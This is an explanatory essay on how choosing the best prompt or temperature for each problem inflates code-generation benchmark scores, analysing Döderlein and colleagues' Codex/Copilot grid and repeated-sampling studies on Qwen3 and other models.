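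*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, by Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, reports both effects for SAT solvers, which are programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Researchers compare the single best solver with a "virtual best solver", which takes the fastest solver for each formula. They usually run each solver once per formula, although many solvers make random choices, so their running times vary from run to run.

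Cameron and colleagues first considered identical copies of one solver. If its running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 copies takes 35 seconds on average. The virtual best solver then looks 20 times as fast as any single copy, even though all the copies are equally good.

They then ran 21 real randomised solvers 50 times on each of 50 randomly generated formulas. The score was the average running time, with each failure counted as 50,000 seconds.

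| Score | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Single best solver | 21,350 |
| Best solver for each formula, chosen by its average over 50 runs | 8,367 |
| Best solver for each formula, from one run of each | 5,961 |

Most of the improvement was real, but a little over 15% was due to chance. The true share due to chance is probably somewhat higher, because the 8,367-second figure also comes from choosing and scoring a solver on the same 50 runs. The bias grew with the number of solvers and shrank with the number of runs.

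An inflated maximum also makes selectors look worse than they are. In the example with settings A and B, sampling one program per setting gives a reported per-problem best of 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%. A selector that scores 50% closes half of the real gap between 40% and 60%, but only 36% of the apparent gap between 40% and 68%. Cameron and colleagues concluded that the best existing SAT selectors were much closer to optimal than researchers had thought.

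### One choice for the benchmark or one for each problem

Choosing a single setting by its benchmark score also produces a winner's curse, but a much smaller one. Suppose again that ten settings each have a 30% chance of solving any problem, and that each generates one program for each of HumanEval's 164 problems. Each setting's score is an average of 164 results, with a standard deviation of √(0.21 / 164), or 3.6 points. The highest of the ten scores is about 1.54 × 3.6 = 5.5 points too high on average, compared with 67 points when the best setting is chosen separately for each problem.

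A larger benchmark reduces only one of the two biases. The bias from choosing one setting shrinks as 1/√N, so it falls to 1.7 points with 1,640 problems. The per-problem bias stays at 67 points however many problems there are, because each one adds the same expected excess. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, prove the same 1/√N rate for the top score on a leaderboard of closely matched models. A setting can also come out ahead because it happens to suit the benchmark's particular problems, which is a form of data noise, and that advantage shrinks at the same rate.

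A larger benchmark can make the inflated figure look more trustworthy. With 164 problems, the reported per-problem best of 97% has a standard error of only 1.3 points. Adding problems would shrink the standard error but leave the figure 67 points too high.

With m settings and N problems, an evaluator who uses one setting throughout has m possible reports, while one who chooses a setting separately for each problem has mᴺ. For ten settings and 164 problems, that is 10¹⁶⁴ ways to assign settings to problems, and taking the best setting for each problem selects the assignment with the highest score.

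The size of the bias depends on these counts. If M estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the expected value of the largest error is at most s√(2 ln M). Each possible report averages N problems, so s = σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the error on a single problem.

- One setting for the whole benchmark: M = m, and the limit is σ√(2 ln m / N).
- One setting for each problem: M = mᴺ, so ln M = N ln m, and the limit is σ√(2 ln m).

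In the per-problem case, N cancels because adding problems reduces the noise in each possible report but increases the number of possible reports just fast enough to offset that reduction.

### The reported best as pass@m

With one program per setting, the reported per-problem best is a familiar quantity under another name. The highest of m results that are each 0 or 1 is 1 if any program passed. For problem i, its expected value is

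1 − (1 − p(i, 1)) × (1 − p(i, 2)) × … × (1 − p(i, m))

This is pass@m with one attempt at each of m settings, so reporting it as pass@1 understates the number of attempts by a factor of m. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, use the same product for the probability that K attempts at K temperatures all fail. Wu and colleagues pool all attempts from every temperature and label the result Pass@All.

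A fair baseline is therefore m programs at the default setting. In the pure-chance case, ten programs at the default setting and one program at each of ten settings both give 97%, so varying the setting adds nothing.

In the example with settings A and B, variety does help:

| Two programs per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Both at setting A | 60% |
| One at each setting | 68% |
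| Both at the right setting for the problem | 84% |

Two programs generated at setting A solve 84% of the problems that suit A and 36% of the others, which averages 60%. One program from each setting solves 68% of both kinds, and the user doesn't need to know which kind a problem is. So a user can benefit somewhat from differences between problems without a selector, if they can make several attempts and have tests to recognise the one that works.

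If 20 copies of a randomised SAT solver run side by side on 20 processors, the first to finish will take 35 seconds on average. That figure is too low only for someone who runs a single copy. Similarly, a programmer who runs all ten settings and tests every program will succeed 97% of the time, but one who picks a setting and runs it once will succeed 30% of the time.

With more than one program per setting, the reported per-problem best no longer exactly equals pass@m. It falls from pass@m towards the true per-problem best as n, the number of programs per setting, grows. The equivalence returns if the evaluator computes pass@k from only k programs per setting, because each setting's estimate is then 1 if any program passed and 0 otherwise. For example, with 100 programs at each of the 114 Codex settings, a problem's highest pass@100 is 100% if any of its 11,400 programs passed.

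### Temperature 0

At temperature 0, p(i, j) is either 0 or 1, so the chance gap is zero. This assumes, as Orly and colleagues note, that no outside source of randomness remains. Cameron and colleagues likewise expected deterministic solvers to add almost nothing to the bias, because their running times hardly vary.

But the choice still uses the test results. Suppose an evaluator runs ten prompt wordings at temperature 0. Each wording solves an independent random 30% of the problems, because small changes in the text affect which program the model writes in ways unrelated to the task. The share of problems that at least one wording solves is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

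This is the same figure as in the pure-chance case, but it is now the true per-problem best, so 67 points move from the chance gap to the selector gap. Rerunning the chosen wordings would reproduce the full figure. A user with a new problem would still succeed 30% of the time, because nothing in the problem's text indicates which wording will work. The selector gap is therefore an upper limit on what a selector could gain, and a practical selector may gain nothing.

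Fixing the random seed has the same effect at any temperature. Wang describes both a fixed seed and a low temperature as brittle ways to reduce prediction noise, because they work only for the exact same model. A fixed seed makes a lucky success repeatable, but another seed might have produced a program that fails. An evaluator who tried ten seeds and kept the best one for each problem would get 97% in this example too.

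Real systems are not perfectly deterministic at temperature 0. If every run produced the same program, pass@1 and pass@100 would be equal. Döderlein and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 52.67% and a pass@100 of 56.10% at the best single setting for Codex, which used temperature 0. Some runs therefore passed and others failed on at least a few problems, so a small gap due to chance remains.

### Fresh samples and fresh problems

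An evaluator can check a reported per-problem best result by rerunning the chosen settings on the same problems or by testing on new problems. The example with settings A and B shows that these checks measure different things.

With one program per setting, the reported per-problem best is 68%. The evaluator keeps whichever setting passed and picks at random if both passed or both failed. On a problem that suits A:

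- A passes and B fails with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.
- B passes and A fails with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.
- The remaining 44% are ties, and half of them go to each setting.

The evaluator therefore chooses the right setting 70% of the time. New programs generated at the chosen settings succeed 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the time.

Of the 20-point fall in the score, 8 points are the chance gap between 68% and 60%. The other 12 come from choosing the wrong setting for 30% of the problems, which lowers the success rate on each of them by 40 points. Berman and colleagues call this loss regret, and show that it always equals the amount by which the estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value, minus the amount by which it exceeds the best option's true value. Because regret is never negative, the score on fresh samples is, on average, equal to or below the true per-problem best.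 With 100 programs per setting, the evaluator would almost never choose wrongly in this example, and the reported score, the true per-problem best and the score on fresh samples would all be about 60%.

An evaluator who has already generated 100 programs per setting can choose the best setting using 50 of them and score it on the other 50, so that the score comes from fresh samples. Each choice then rests on half as much data. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, methods of this kind removed bias best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when the options were far apart.

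The evaluator also can't reach 48% on new problems, because the settings were chosen only for problems already tested. Without a selector, the evaluator has to use one setting for every new problem and scores 40%.

| Case | Reported | Fresh samples, same problems | Fresh problems, no selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal settings, one program each | 97% | 30% | 30% |
| Settings A and B, one program each | 68% | 48% | 40% |
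| Ten wordings at temperature 0, no pattern | 97% | 97% | 30% |

Drawing fresh samples removes the part of the gap due to chance. Testing on fresh problems also removes the advantage of having seen how each setting did on the same problem. At temperature 0, a rerun on the same problems reproduces the full 97%, so it can't show what success rate a user would get.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between two questions about prompt tuning. The retrospective question is which candidate looked best on the data used in the search. The operational question is how well the whole procedure would do on average if someone ran it again and used the result on new tasks. They take this average over the tuning data, the randomness of the tuning method and the new task. Deterministic output removes one source of randomness, but the average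 still includes the new task.

To apply that definition to a per-problem choice, the evaluator needs a rule that takes a new problem's text and returns a setting. In the example with A and B, a rule that is right 75% of the time would score 50% on new problems, and users could get the extra 10 points over a single setting. This check works only if the evaluator applies the rule before looking at the new problems' test results. Picking the best setting for each new problem after seeing the results would give 68% again.

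A score doesn't need to carry over to other problems when the aim is to solve particular ones, such as an important open question in mathematics. Wang accepts measuring prediction noise alone in that case. The solver can try every setting and keep any answer that passes, because they need only one correct answer.

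## The grid experiment on Codex and Copilot

Döderlein and colleagues ran 19 prompts at six temperatures on HumanEval and generated 100 programs for every problem at each of the 114 settings. We can use their tables to divide most of the rise from 22.44% to 79.27% among the three gaps. More than half of the rise comes from changing the setting once for all problems, most of the rest comes from differences between problems that no user could have known about in advance, and only a small part comes from luck.

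### Two tools from one model family

Codex had an API, which lets other software send it requests, so the team could choose the temperature and ask for many programs at once. They used temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. They left top-p at its default of 1 because OpenAI advised against changing both parameters together.

Copilot allowed much less control. When the team asked for several programs, it sometimes returned a whole file and sometimes only the missing part. They therefore took one program per prompt at Copilot's default settings. To avoid typing every prompt into an editor, they sent requests directly to the software behind the editor extension. Copilot then received only the prompt, the file name and the programming language, which is less context than it normally gets.

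The HumanEval grid contains 11,400 Codex programs per problem, or about 1.9 million programs. Döderlein and colleagues had free access to Codex and estimate that an experiment like this could otherwise cost thousands of dollars. They write that HumanEval has 146 problems, but their percentages fit only the standard 164. For example, 98.78% is 162 out of 164, and no whole number out of 146 gives that figure.

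The LeetCode experiment was much more limited. The 300 problems were split equally between easy, medium and hard, and the team tried only two variations on them, one that removed the description and one that masked the function's name. They calculated the per-problem best only for HumanEval. Luck would have inflated the per-problem best far more on LeetCode than on HumanEval, because each setting produced only one program per LeetCode problem.

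The 2022 version acknowledges that others couldn't be sure of repeating its experiment, because Codex and Copilot ran on company servers and their owners could change them at any time. A journal version, *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (Döderlein, Kouadio and colleagues, 2025), helps with this by adding StarCoder2, a code model whose weights anyone can download. The 22.44% and 79.27% figures come from the 2022 version.

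### From 22.44% to 79.27%

| Setting | Pass@1 | Gain in points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 22.44% | | |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.2 | 38.8% | 16.4 | Tuning |
| Best single setting: "Complexity" prompt, temperature 0 | 52.67% | 13.9 | Tuning |
| Best setting for each problem | 79.27% | 26.6 | Selector and chance |

The two tuning steps apply the same change to every problem and add 30.2 of the 56.8 points, so more than half of the rise does not depend on per-problem choices.

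The default is also a weak baseline for someone who wants one program. Chen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that 0.2 was the best temperature for pass@1 in a smaller Codex model. Using that temperature would have given a baseline of 38.8%, which is 40.5 points below the per-problem best. Döderlein and colleagues also advise against the default temperature for pass@1. The default works better for generating many programs per problem. With 100 programs each, it solves 98.78% of the problems, while the best single setting for pass@1 solves 56.10%.

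The gain from the Complexity prompt depends on the temperature and the tool. At temperature 0 the prompt scores 52.67%, but at 1.0 it scores 22.85%, almost the same as the original prompt. Adding the same text to Copilot's prompts lowered its score from 31.1% to 16.46%, even though Copilot uses a model from the same family. A tuning gain is therefore available to everyone who uses the same model at the same temperature, but it may disappear or become a loss with a different tool or temperature.

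The best single setting had the highest of 114 averages, and its score comes from the same problems used to choose it. Luck in generating the programs could have raised that score by about one point at most, because each average is based on 16,400 programs and so has a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points.

The choice of problems matters more. At temperature 0, Codex either passes or fails most problems every time, so a score near 50% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 4 points. The Complexity prompt scored 49.99% at temperature 0.2, and the "Algorithm" prompt scored 49.22% at temperature 0. Either could have come first on a different set of similar problems. A gain of 30 points over the default is much too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but a programmer who adopted the winning setting should probably expect a little less than 52.67% on new problems.

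### Luck at temperature 1.0, wording at temperature 0

The last 26.6 points combine the selector gap and the chance gap. Separating the two exactly would require the results for individual problems. But Döderlein and colleagues also held the temperature fixed and chose only the best of the 19 prompts for each problem, and these scores allow a rough division.

| Temperature | Pass@1, best prompt for each problem | Pass@100, best prompt for each problem |
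|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 74.99% | 79.27% |
| 0.2 | 65.23% | 99.39% |
| 0.4 | 56.83% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 49.93% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 41.37% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 30.47% | 100% |

At temperature 1.0, choosing the best prompt for each problem raises pass@1 from 22.44% to 30.47%, but luck alone could produce this gain. Suppose all 19 prompts were equally good and every program had a 22.44% chance of passing. With 100 programs per prompt, the observed success rates would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the highest of the 19 would average about 30%. Real problems differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure slightly. Some prompts are clearly worse than others on average, but this result is not good evidence that different problems need different prompts at temperature 1.0.

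Luck can explain much less at temperature 0. If Codex had been deterministic, pass@1 and pass@100 would both equal the share of problems that at least one of the 19 prompts solved. The actual figures are close to this. At least one of the 1,900 programs passed on 130 of the 164 problems, or 79.27%. On those 130 problems, the best prompt for each problem produced a passing program about 95% of the time on average.

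Luck can only slightly inflate a success rate near 95% over 100 programs, so rerunning the chosen prompts should reproduce most of the 74.99%. Luck would have added the most, about 5 points, if all 19 prompts were equally good on every problem, but they weren't, because no single prompt scored above 52.67%. The true per-problem best is therefore probably at least 70%, and having other temperatures to choose from can't lower it.

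On this estimate, the selector gap makes up at least two-thirds of the last 26.6 points. The chance gap is at most about 9 points, less than a sixth of the whole rise from the default. The estimate assumes that the 100 programs for each prompt were independent. If programs generated in the same request at temperature 0 tended to pass or fail together, a rerun could differ more than estimated.

So the winner's curse explains only a small part of the 79.27%. But a selector gap at temperature 0 may be useless in practice, as it was in the earlier example where ten wordings each solved a random set of problems.

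The 19 prompts mostly solved the same problems. If the Complexity and Algorithm prompts had solved problems independently at temperature 0, those two would have covered 76% of the benchmark, more than the 74.99% from choosing among all 19. Each prompt also solved some problems that others missed, but the averages don't show whether the text of those problems would indicate which prompt to use.

Choosing only the temperature for each problem adds less. It raises the success rate from 38.8% (every problem at temperature 0.2) to 50.15% with the original prompt, and from 52.67% (every problem at temperature 0) to 62.98% with the Complexity prompt. Up to about 6 of these 10 or 11 points could come from luck in picking the best of six temperatures. The rest of the gain suggests that the best temperature differs between some problems.

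An analyst could directly measure the gap due to chance by using half of the existing programs to choose each problem's setting and the other half to score it. According to the paper, the data are on a companion website, so this would not require running Codex again.

The tables give 79.27% both as the pass@1 score for the best of all 114 settings and as the pass@100 score for the best prompt at temperature 0. These are different quantities, and the tables don't show whether the match is a coincidence or a copying error, though the data could. If the pass@1 figure is an error, the correct value is still at least 74.99%, because the 114 settings include all 19 prompts at temperature 0.

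### Ten attempts at a single setting

Identifying the best setting for each problem took 11,400 programs and a set of tests. A user who has tests can also make several attempts at one setting, so the per-problem best is worth comparing with the results of repeated attempts.

| Programs scored per problem | Setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best for each problem | 79.27% |
| 10 | Default | 71.70% |
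| 10 | Algorithm prompt, temperature 0.6 | 82.84% |
| 100 | Default | 98.78% |

Generating ten programs per problem at the default setting recovers 87% of the apparent gain from choosing the best setting for each problem. Generating ten with the Algorithm prompt at temperature 0.6 does better than choosing the best setting for each problem, and it doesn't require knowing which setting suits which problem. That setting was also selected on these problems, but its lead over the others is small. The next four best settings for pass@10 each solve more than 81% of the problems.

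Generating one program from each of the 19 prompts at temperature 0 would solve between 75% and 79% of the problems. Generating ten programs from one well-chosen setting at a higher temperature solves more, so a programmer who can test several programs gains less from varying the prompt at temperature 0.

A perfect selector would still be valuable to someone who can't test programs, because 79.27% is the success rate for a single program. Combining the two approaches, with ten programs from the best setting for each problem, Codex solved 95.59% of the problems, although luck in choosing the setting also raises this figure.

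The same trade-off between one attempt and many appeared later in ChatGPT. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) assessed 27,400 requests and found that ChatGPT gave more correct answers overall at low temperatures, but solved fewer different tasks when the same prompt was repeated. Temperature had a marginal effect, and top-p a much stronger one. Döderlein and colleagues kept top-p fixed, so their grid may have left out a parameter that matters.

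### The phrase that rescued one problem

Döderlein and colleagues introduce their subject with the problem `choose_num`. Copilot's first program searched upwards from the bottom of the range and returned the first even number it found. After the team added "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem." to the prompt, Copilot solved it with a program that rounds the lower limit up and the upper limit down to even numbers, then returns the larger of the two.

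Across HumanEval, the same sentence lowered Copilot's score from 31.1% to 21.95%, or from 51 solved problems to 36. It also lowered Codex's score at its default temperature, from 22.44% to 17.38%. Anyone who tried the sentence only on `choose_num` would have misjudged its usefulness.

An evaluator who added the sentence only after a failure would count the problems it fixed but miss the ones it broke, so her score could only rise. Adding the same sentence to all 164 problems reduces the number solved by 15.

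Döderlein and colleagues use the example to show that the wording can determine whether a program passes. They don't claim that the sentence helps in general, and they publish the lower average. But since Copilot wrote only one program per prompt, even the claim about wording needs support from the benchmark-wide results.

### Eighteen variations and 144 tests

The team used t-tests to compare each of the 18 variations with the original prompt on Copilot's pass@1 and on Codex's pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. For each comparison, they tested separately whether the variation scored worse and whether it scored better. That makes 144 tests at the 0.05 level, and the team did not correct for multiple testing. If none of the variations had any effect, about seven tests would still be significant by chance.

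The main finding holds despite this problem. Ten of the 18 variations made Copilot significantly worse, when chance alone would produce about one. A correction might remove some of the ten, but not the overall pattern. The tests also treat the two sets of results as independent, although both come from the same problems. A paired test, which compares the two prompts problem by problem, would cancel out differences in difficulty and could detect smaller effects.

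Only three variations significantly improved Codex's pass@1 at its default temperature, and each named an author at the top of the file. Codex scored 24.63% with the name of Andrey Petrov, the lead author of a widely used Python library, and 24.16% with that of Jean-Baptiste Döderlein, the paper's first author, whom the team included as a random name. The programmer's reputation therefore probably has little to do with the benefit. Copilot's score fell to 20.12% with Petrov's name and 17.68% with Döderlein's.

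Each Codex score is based on 16,400 programs, so a gain of about two points is larger than randomness in generation would normally produce. The gain is therefore real on these 164 problems, but it may not extend to others, because a different set could easily shift the comparison by a point or two.

### Removing the description and adding a link

On HumanEval, removing the task description lowered the scores, as one would expect, from 22.44% to 7.74% for Codex and from 31.1% to 8.54% for Copilot. On LeetCode, the same change sometimes helped. Codex's score at its default temperature rose from 30.3% to 41.0% in Python and by about 5 points in Java and C++, but fell by between 2.7 and 6.6 points in C#, JavaScript and C. In Python, removing the description improved the score at all six temperatures.

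Döderlein and colleagues suspect that the model recites solutions from its training data instead of working them out. Many public code repositories contain solutions to LeetCode problems. Without the description, the model has only the function signature, which may lead the model more directly to one of those solutions.

Two other results fit this explanation. Masking the function's name reduced Codex's LeetCode scores by 9.3 to 19.7 points, depending on the language, but its HumanEval score by only 2.7. This makes sense if Codex recognises LeetCode problems by name. On LeetCode with the original prompt, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 raised Codex's JavaScript score from 32.3% to 70.3%. A low temperature would help a model repeat a memorised program exactly, though it can help with unfamiliar problems too.

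The strongest evidence came when Döderlein and colleagues tried to explain why their Copilot scores differed from those of Nguyen and Nadi, who had tested it on 33 LeetCode problems. Nguyen and Nadi had corrected simple syntax mistakes by hand, which may explain their better results in Java and C. Their prompts also began with a comment containing a link to the problem on LeetCode. When Döderlein and colleagues used this format on their own 300 problems, Copilot's results improved in all six languages.

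| Language | Without the link | With the link | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 33.7% | 49.0% | 15.3 |
| JavaScript | 37.3% | 47.3% | 10.0 |
| C | 18.7% | 28.0% | 9.3 |
| C# | 44.3% | 50.3% | 6.0 |
| C++ | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Java | 46.3% | 51.0% | 4.7 |

Each score is based on 300 programs, so any one of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but six gains in the same direction are unlikely to be. The link adds nothing to the description of the task. Döderlein and colleagues conclude that the link can lead Copilot to recite existing solutions. They consider the improvement unfair and removed links from their main experiment.

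Of the three gaps, adding the link would count toward the tuning gap, because it is a single change that raises the score across the benchmark. It needs no selector, and much of the gain would probably survive a rerun. But a programmer with a new problem has no link to add. If the best setting works by helping the model remember the benchmark, part of the tuning gap can be as unavailable to users as the selector gap. This is less of a concern for the 79.27%, because HumanEval's problems were new when OpenAI wrote them.

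### An upper bound on what

Döderlein and colleagues call the 79.27% success rate "unrealistic and unusable in practice", because nobody has a rule for finding the best temperature and prompt for each problem in advance. They defend it as an upper bound on what varying them can achieve, and as a reason to look for such a rule.

The abstract is less clear. It compares "up to 79.27% of success rate in one-shot" with 22.44% for Codex in its default settings and 31.1% for Copilot. It says this potential is hard to realise because the best settings differ between problems, but it doesn't mention that the team chose the settings after seeing the test results, or that one setting for all problems reaches 52.67%. "One-shot" correctly describes the score, which is the success rate for a single program, but the search that produced the score used 11,400 programs per problem.

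An upper bound is the right quantity for deciding whether to build a selector, because the project would not be worth starting if a perfect one could add only two points. For this decision, the bound should be compared with 52.67%, the success rate of the best single setting, since that is the selector's real alternative. A perfect selector would gain 26.6 points at face value, or perhaps 18 to 26 after allowing for luck, and a real one would gain only part of that.

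It can also be right to ask what a model can be made to do. A security tester who wants to know whether a model can write a working attack program shouldn't rely on its default success rate, because an attacker can change the settings and try again. Even 79.27% is too low for the tester's question, because an attacker who can retry isn't limited to one program. Within 100 programs, Codex solved 98.78% of HumanEval at the default setting and every problem at each of four other settings.

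The bound also applies only to the settings in the grid. Adding a setting can raise the best result for a problem but never lower it, so an evaluator could raise the figure by adding arbitrary wordings, without improving the model. Leaving out a setting can lower the figure. If Döderlein and colleagues had reported a per-problem best for LeetCode, excluding the link would probably have lowered it.

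Their practical advice doesn't depend on the 79.27%. They recommend temperatures of 0 or 0.2 when the user wants one program and 0.6 to 1.0 when the user can examine 10 or 100. They urge companies to tune the temperature of their coding tools, but decline to recommend a general recipe for rewriting prompts. They also suggest a tool that would generate programs with several prompts and temperatures and discard those that fail the tests. Its developers wouldn't need to know the best setting for each problem, and they could honestly report its success rate as pass@k, where k is the number of programs it generates.

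## Repeated-sampling experiments on whether each problem has its own best temperature

In the Codex grid, choosing the best of six temperatures for each problem raised the success rate by 10 or 11 points, but up to about 6 of those points could have come from luck. Separating the real gain from luck takes more samples than the 100 per setting that Döderlein and colleagues generated. Wu and colleagues generated about 1,000 per problem at each temperature. Orly and colleagues usually generated about 1,500, and 10,000 or more for some hard problems. Their results show that the best temperature differs between problems. But someone who can make several attempts at a problem gains very little from mixing temperatures over using one well-chosen temperature throughout.

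### Pooling thirteen temperatures

Wu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on LiveCodeBench and four other benchmarks covering mathematics and reasoning about what people believe. They used 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with one sample per problem at temperature 0 and 1,024 at each of the others. For the baseline score, a problem counts as solved if any of the 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6 is correct. The pooled score, which counts a correct sample at any temperature, was 7.3 points higher on average.

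On the 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the gains were between 4.0 and 7.4 points:

| Model | Temperature 0.6 only | All temperatures | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 40.0% | 13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0% | 40.0% | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7% | 35.4% | 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.7% | 31.4% | 10 |

The pooled scores describe a user who generates 12,289 programs for every problem and has tests to find the one that works.

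### Twelve times as many samples

The pooled score uses twelve times as many samples as the baseline, so it would probably be higher even if temperature made no difference. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 4,500 attempts at every temperature. The baseline's 1,024 samples would miss it 80% of the time, while the 12,289 pooled samples would solve it 93% of the time. The problem would have a 73% chance of looking like a gain from varying the temperature.

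Orly and colleagues report results for Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench at a fixed temperature of 0.6. Going from 32 to 384 samples, also a twelvefold increase, raised the share of problems solved from 80.9% to 92.0%. Both percentages exclude problems that the model almost never solves. A twelvefold increase starting from 1,024 samples would probably add less.

Wu and colleagues report one comparison of single-temperature and multi-temperature sampling with similar numbers of samples. They ran Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and generated 13,312 samples per problem at a single temperature. The score stopped rising after 1,024 samples. Pooling samples from multiple temperatures gave a score 6.67 points higher, a difference of two problems.

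For the same model and benchmark, the gain over the usual baseline, which used temperature 0.6, was 13.3 points, or four problems. The team's curve for the larger run is at 0.7. If the 6.67-point comparison also used 0.7, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 without any mixing accounts for half of the original gain.

The comparison also depends on how the team treated guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. When a model got at most 32 of 1,024 samples right on a problem, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare its reasoning with human solutions, and they discarded the answers that GPT-5 judged invalid. They say they applied this rule to every model and every AIME problem, so it should cover both sides of the comparison. The larger single-temperature run had solved additional problems before this check, but GPT-5 rejected all of those solutions as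 guesses. The team doesn't report how many answers were rejected on either side or how often GPT-5 misjudges solutions. The two sides differ by only two problems, so a couple of wrong judgments could erase or double the difference.

LiveCodeBench needs no such check because the programs have to pass tests. But the team did not report a larger single-temperature run there, so we can't tell how much of Qwen3-8B's 7.4-point gain comes from temperature and how much from extra samples.

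### Two successes in 1,024

Wu and colleagues illustrate their argument with an AIME problem about counting the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. They conclude that a hard problem may be solvable at one temperature but not at another.

If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, the probability of no successes at 0.9 would be

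(1 − 2/1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 13.5%

This result is too likely under equal success rates to rule them out, especially with so many temperatures compared. If the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at all twelve non-zero temperatures, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no successes at one or more of them.

Even the 13.5% figure overstates the evidence. The rate of 2 in 1,024 is itself an estimate, and it may be too high because the problem makes a good example only if one temperature did better than the other. A fairer calculation takes the two successes as given and assumes that the temperatures are equally good. Each success is then equally likely to occur at either temperature, so both would occur at the same one half the time. With no successes at one temperature, the other would need six to bring this probability below 5%. That threshold applies to a single pair of temperatures chosen in advance,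 but twelve temperatures make 66 pairs for every problem.

The team also found that both successful attempts reduced the problem to sin(5x) = k/7 and counted the solutions, while typical attempts at temperature 0.9 listed approximate crossings and guessed. But 1,022 attempts at 0.7 also failed, and the comparison would be more informative if it showed how often those began with the right approach.

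For rarely solved problems, chance alone makes some temperatures seem to work and others seem not to. If a model has a 1 in 4,500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt at every temperature, the problem will, on average, look solvable at two or three of the twelve temperatures and impossible at the rest.

The run of 13,312 samples is better evidence. If a problem's success rate were 2 in 1,024 at every temperature, a run that long would almost certainly solve it. But lower rates are harder to rule out. If the rate were about 1 in 18,000 at every temperature, the pooled samples would have a little over a 20% chance of solving a problem that the single-temperature run missed. The single-temperature run left ten problems unsolved, so it would not be very surprising if the pooled samples solved two of them.

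### How success changes with temperature on one problem

Orly and colleagues set out to measure each problem's success rate over the whole range of useful temperatures. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench and two other benchmarks. They used 16 to 38 temperatures, depending on the model and benchmark. The lowest was 0.075 and the highest was 4.2. The sampling took about 14,000 GPU hours.

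They describe two typical curves of success rate against temperature. On some problems, the model is always right at temperature 0 and succeeds less often as the temperature rises. On others, it is always wrong at temperature 0, and its success rate rises to a peak at some higher temperature and then falls. Many of the easier problems in the second group peak just above 0, because a little randomness is enough to move the model away from its wrong answer.

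For problems that a model solves fairly often, these differences are too large to be sampling noise, because the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.3 percentage points with 1,500 samples.

Measured success rates need more careful interpretation when a problem is rarely solved. Orly and colleagues attach an exact binomial interval to every measured rate, so even a temperature with no successes has a range of possible rates. If we apply the same method to the AIME example, the interval is 0.07% to 0.45% for 2 successes in 1,024 and 0 to 0.18% for no successes. The intervals overlap, so both results are consistent with a single rate, such as 0.1%.

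The team then fits a smooth curve to each problem's measured success rates across all temperatures, giving less weight to measurements with wider intervals. Each temperature's estimate therefore also depends on the results at nearby temperatures. If no samples succeed at one temperature but a few succeed at the temperatures on either side, the fitted curve does not drop to zero there.

The fitting method allows only one peak, so the fitted curves can't show that each problem has only one best temperature. Orly and colleagues say that very few problems departed from a single-peaked shape, and that noise could explain most of the exceptions.

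They also drop every problem whose fitted success rate stays below 0.1% at all temperatures, because the curves become unreliable. They argue that much harder problems hardly affect results for up to 1,024 attempts. That is less convincing for problems just below the cut-off, since a model with a 0.05% success rate would solve the problem within 1,024 attempts 40% of the time. The cut-off also removes problems with success rates near 1 in 4,500, which are the ones most likely to produce a spurious gain in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. It remains unknown whether such problems have a preferred temperature.

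Among the problems that remain, harder ones are more sensitive to temperature. Orly and colleagues define a problem's efficient range as the temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its peak. On LiveCodeBench, this range shrinks gradually, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in difficulty, and fewer hard problems share an efficient temperature. This supports a milder version of Wu and colleagues' claim, in which hard problems often have different best temperatures but can still be solved at others.

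### Tuning one temperature to the number of attempts

Orly and colleagues used the curves to calculate the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among the available temperatures. They left out one problem at a time, chose the division using the rest, and scored it on the problem left out, so that no division was scored on a problem used to choose it.

For Mistral 7B Instruct on LiveCodeBench, the share of the 359 remaining problems solved was:

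| Attempts | Always 0.3 | Always 1.0 | Best single temperature | Best mix | Equal use of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% (at 0.3) | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.5% (at 0.8) | 47.5% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% (at 0.9) | 74.4% | 67.8% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% (at 1.0) | 89.0% | 83.3% |

No single temperature works well for every number of attempts. The best mix of temperatures generally beats any fixed temperature by about 10% in relative terms (such as 55% instead of 50%) for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of this advantage disappears when the single temperature can change with the number of attempts. Across the four models' LiveCodeBench results for up to 512 attempts, the best mix never beat the best single temperature by more than one percentage point on held-out problems.

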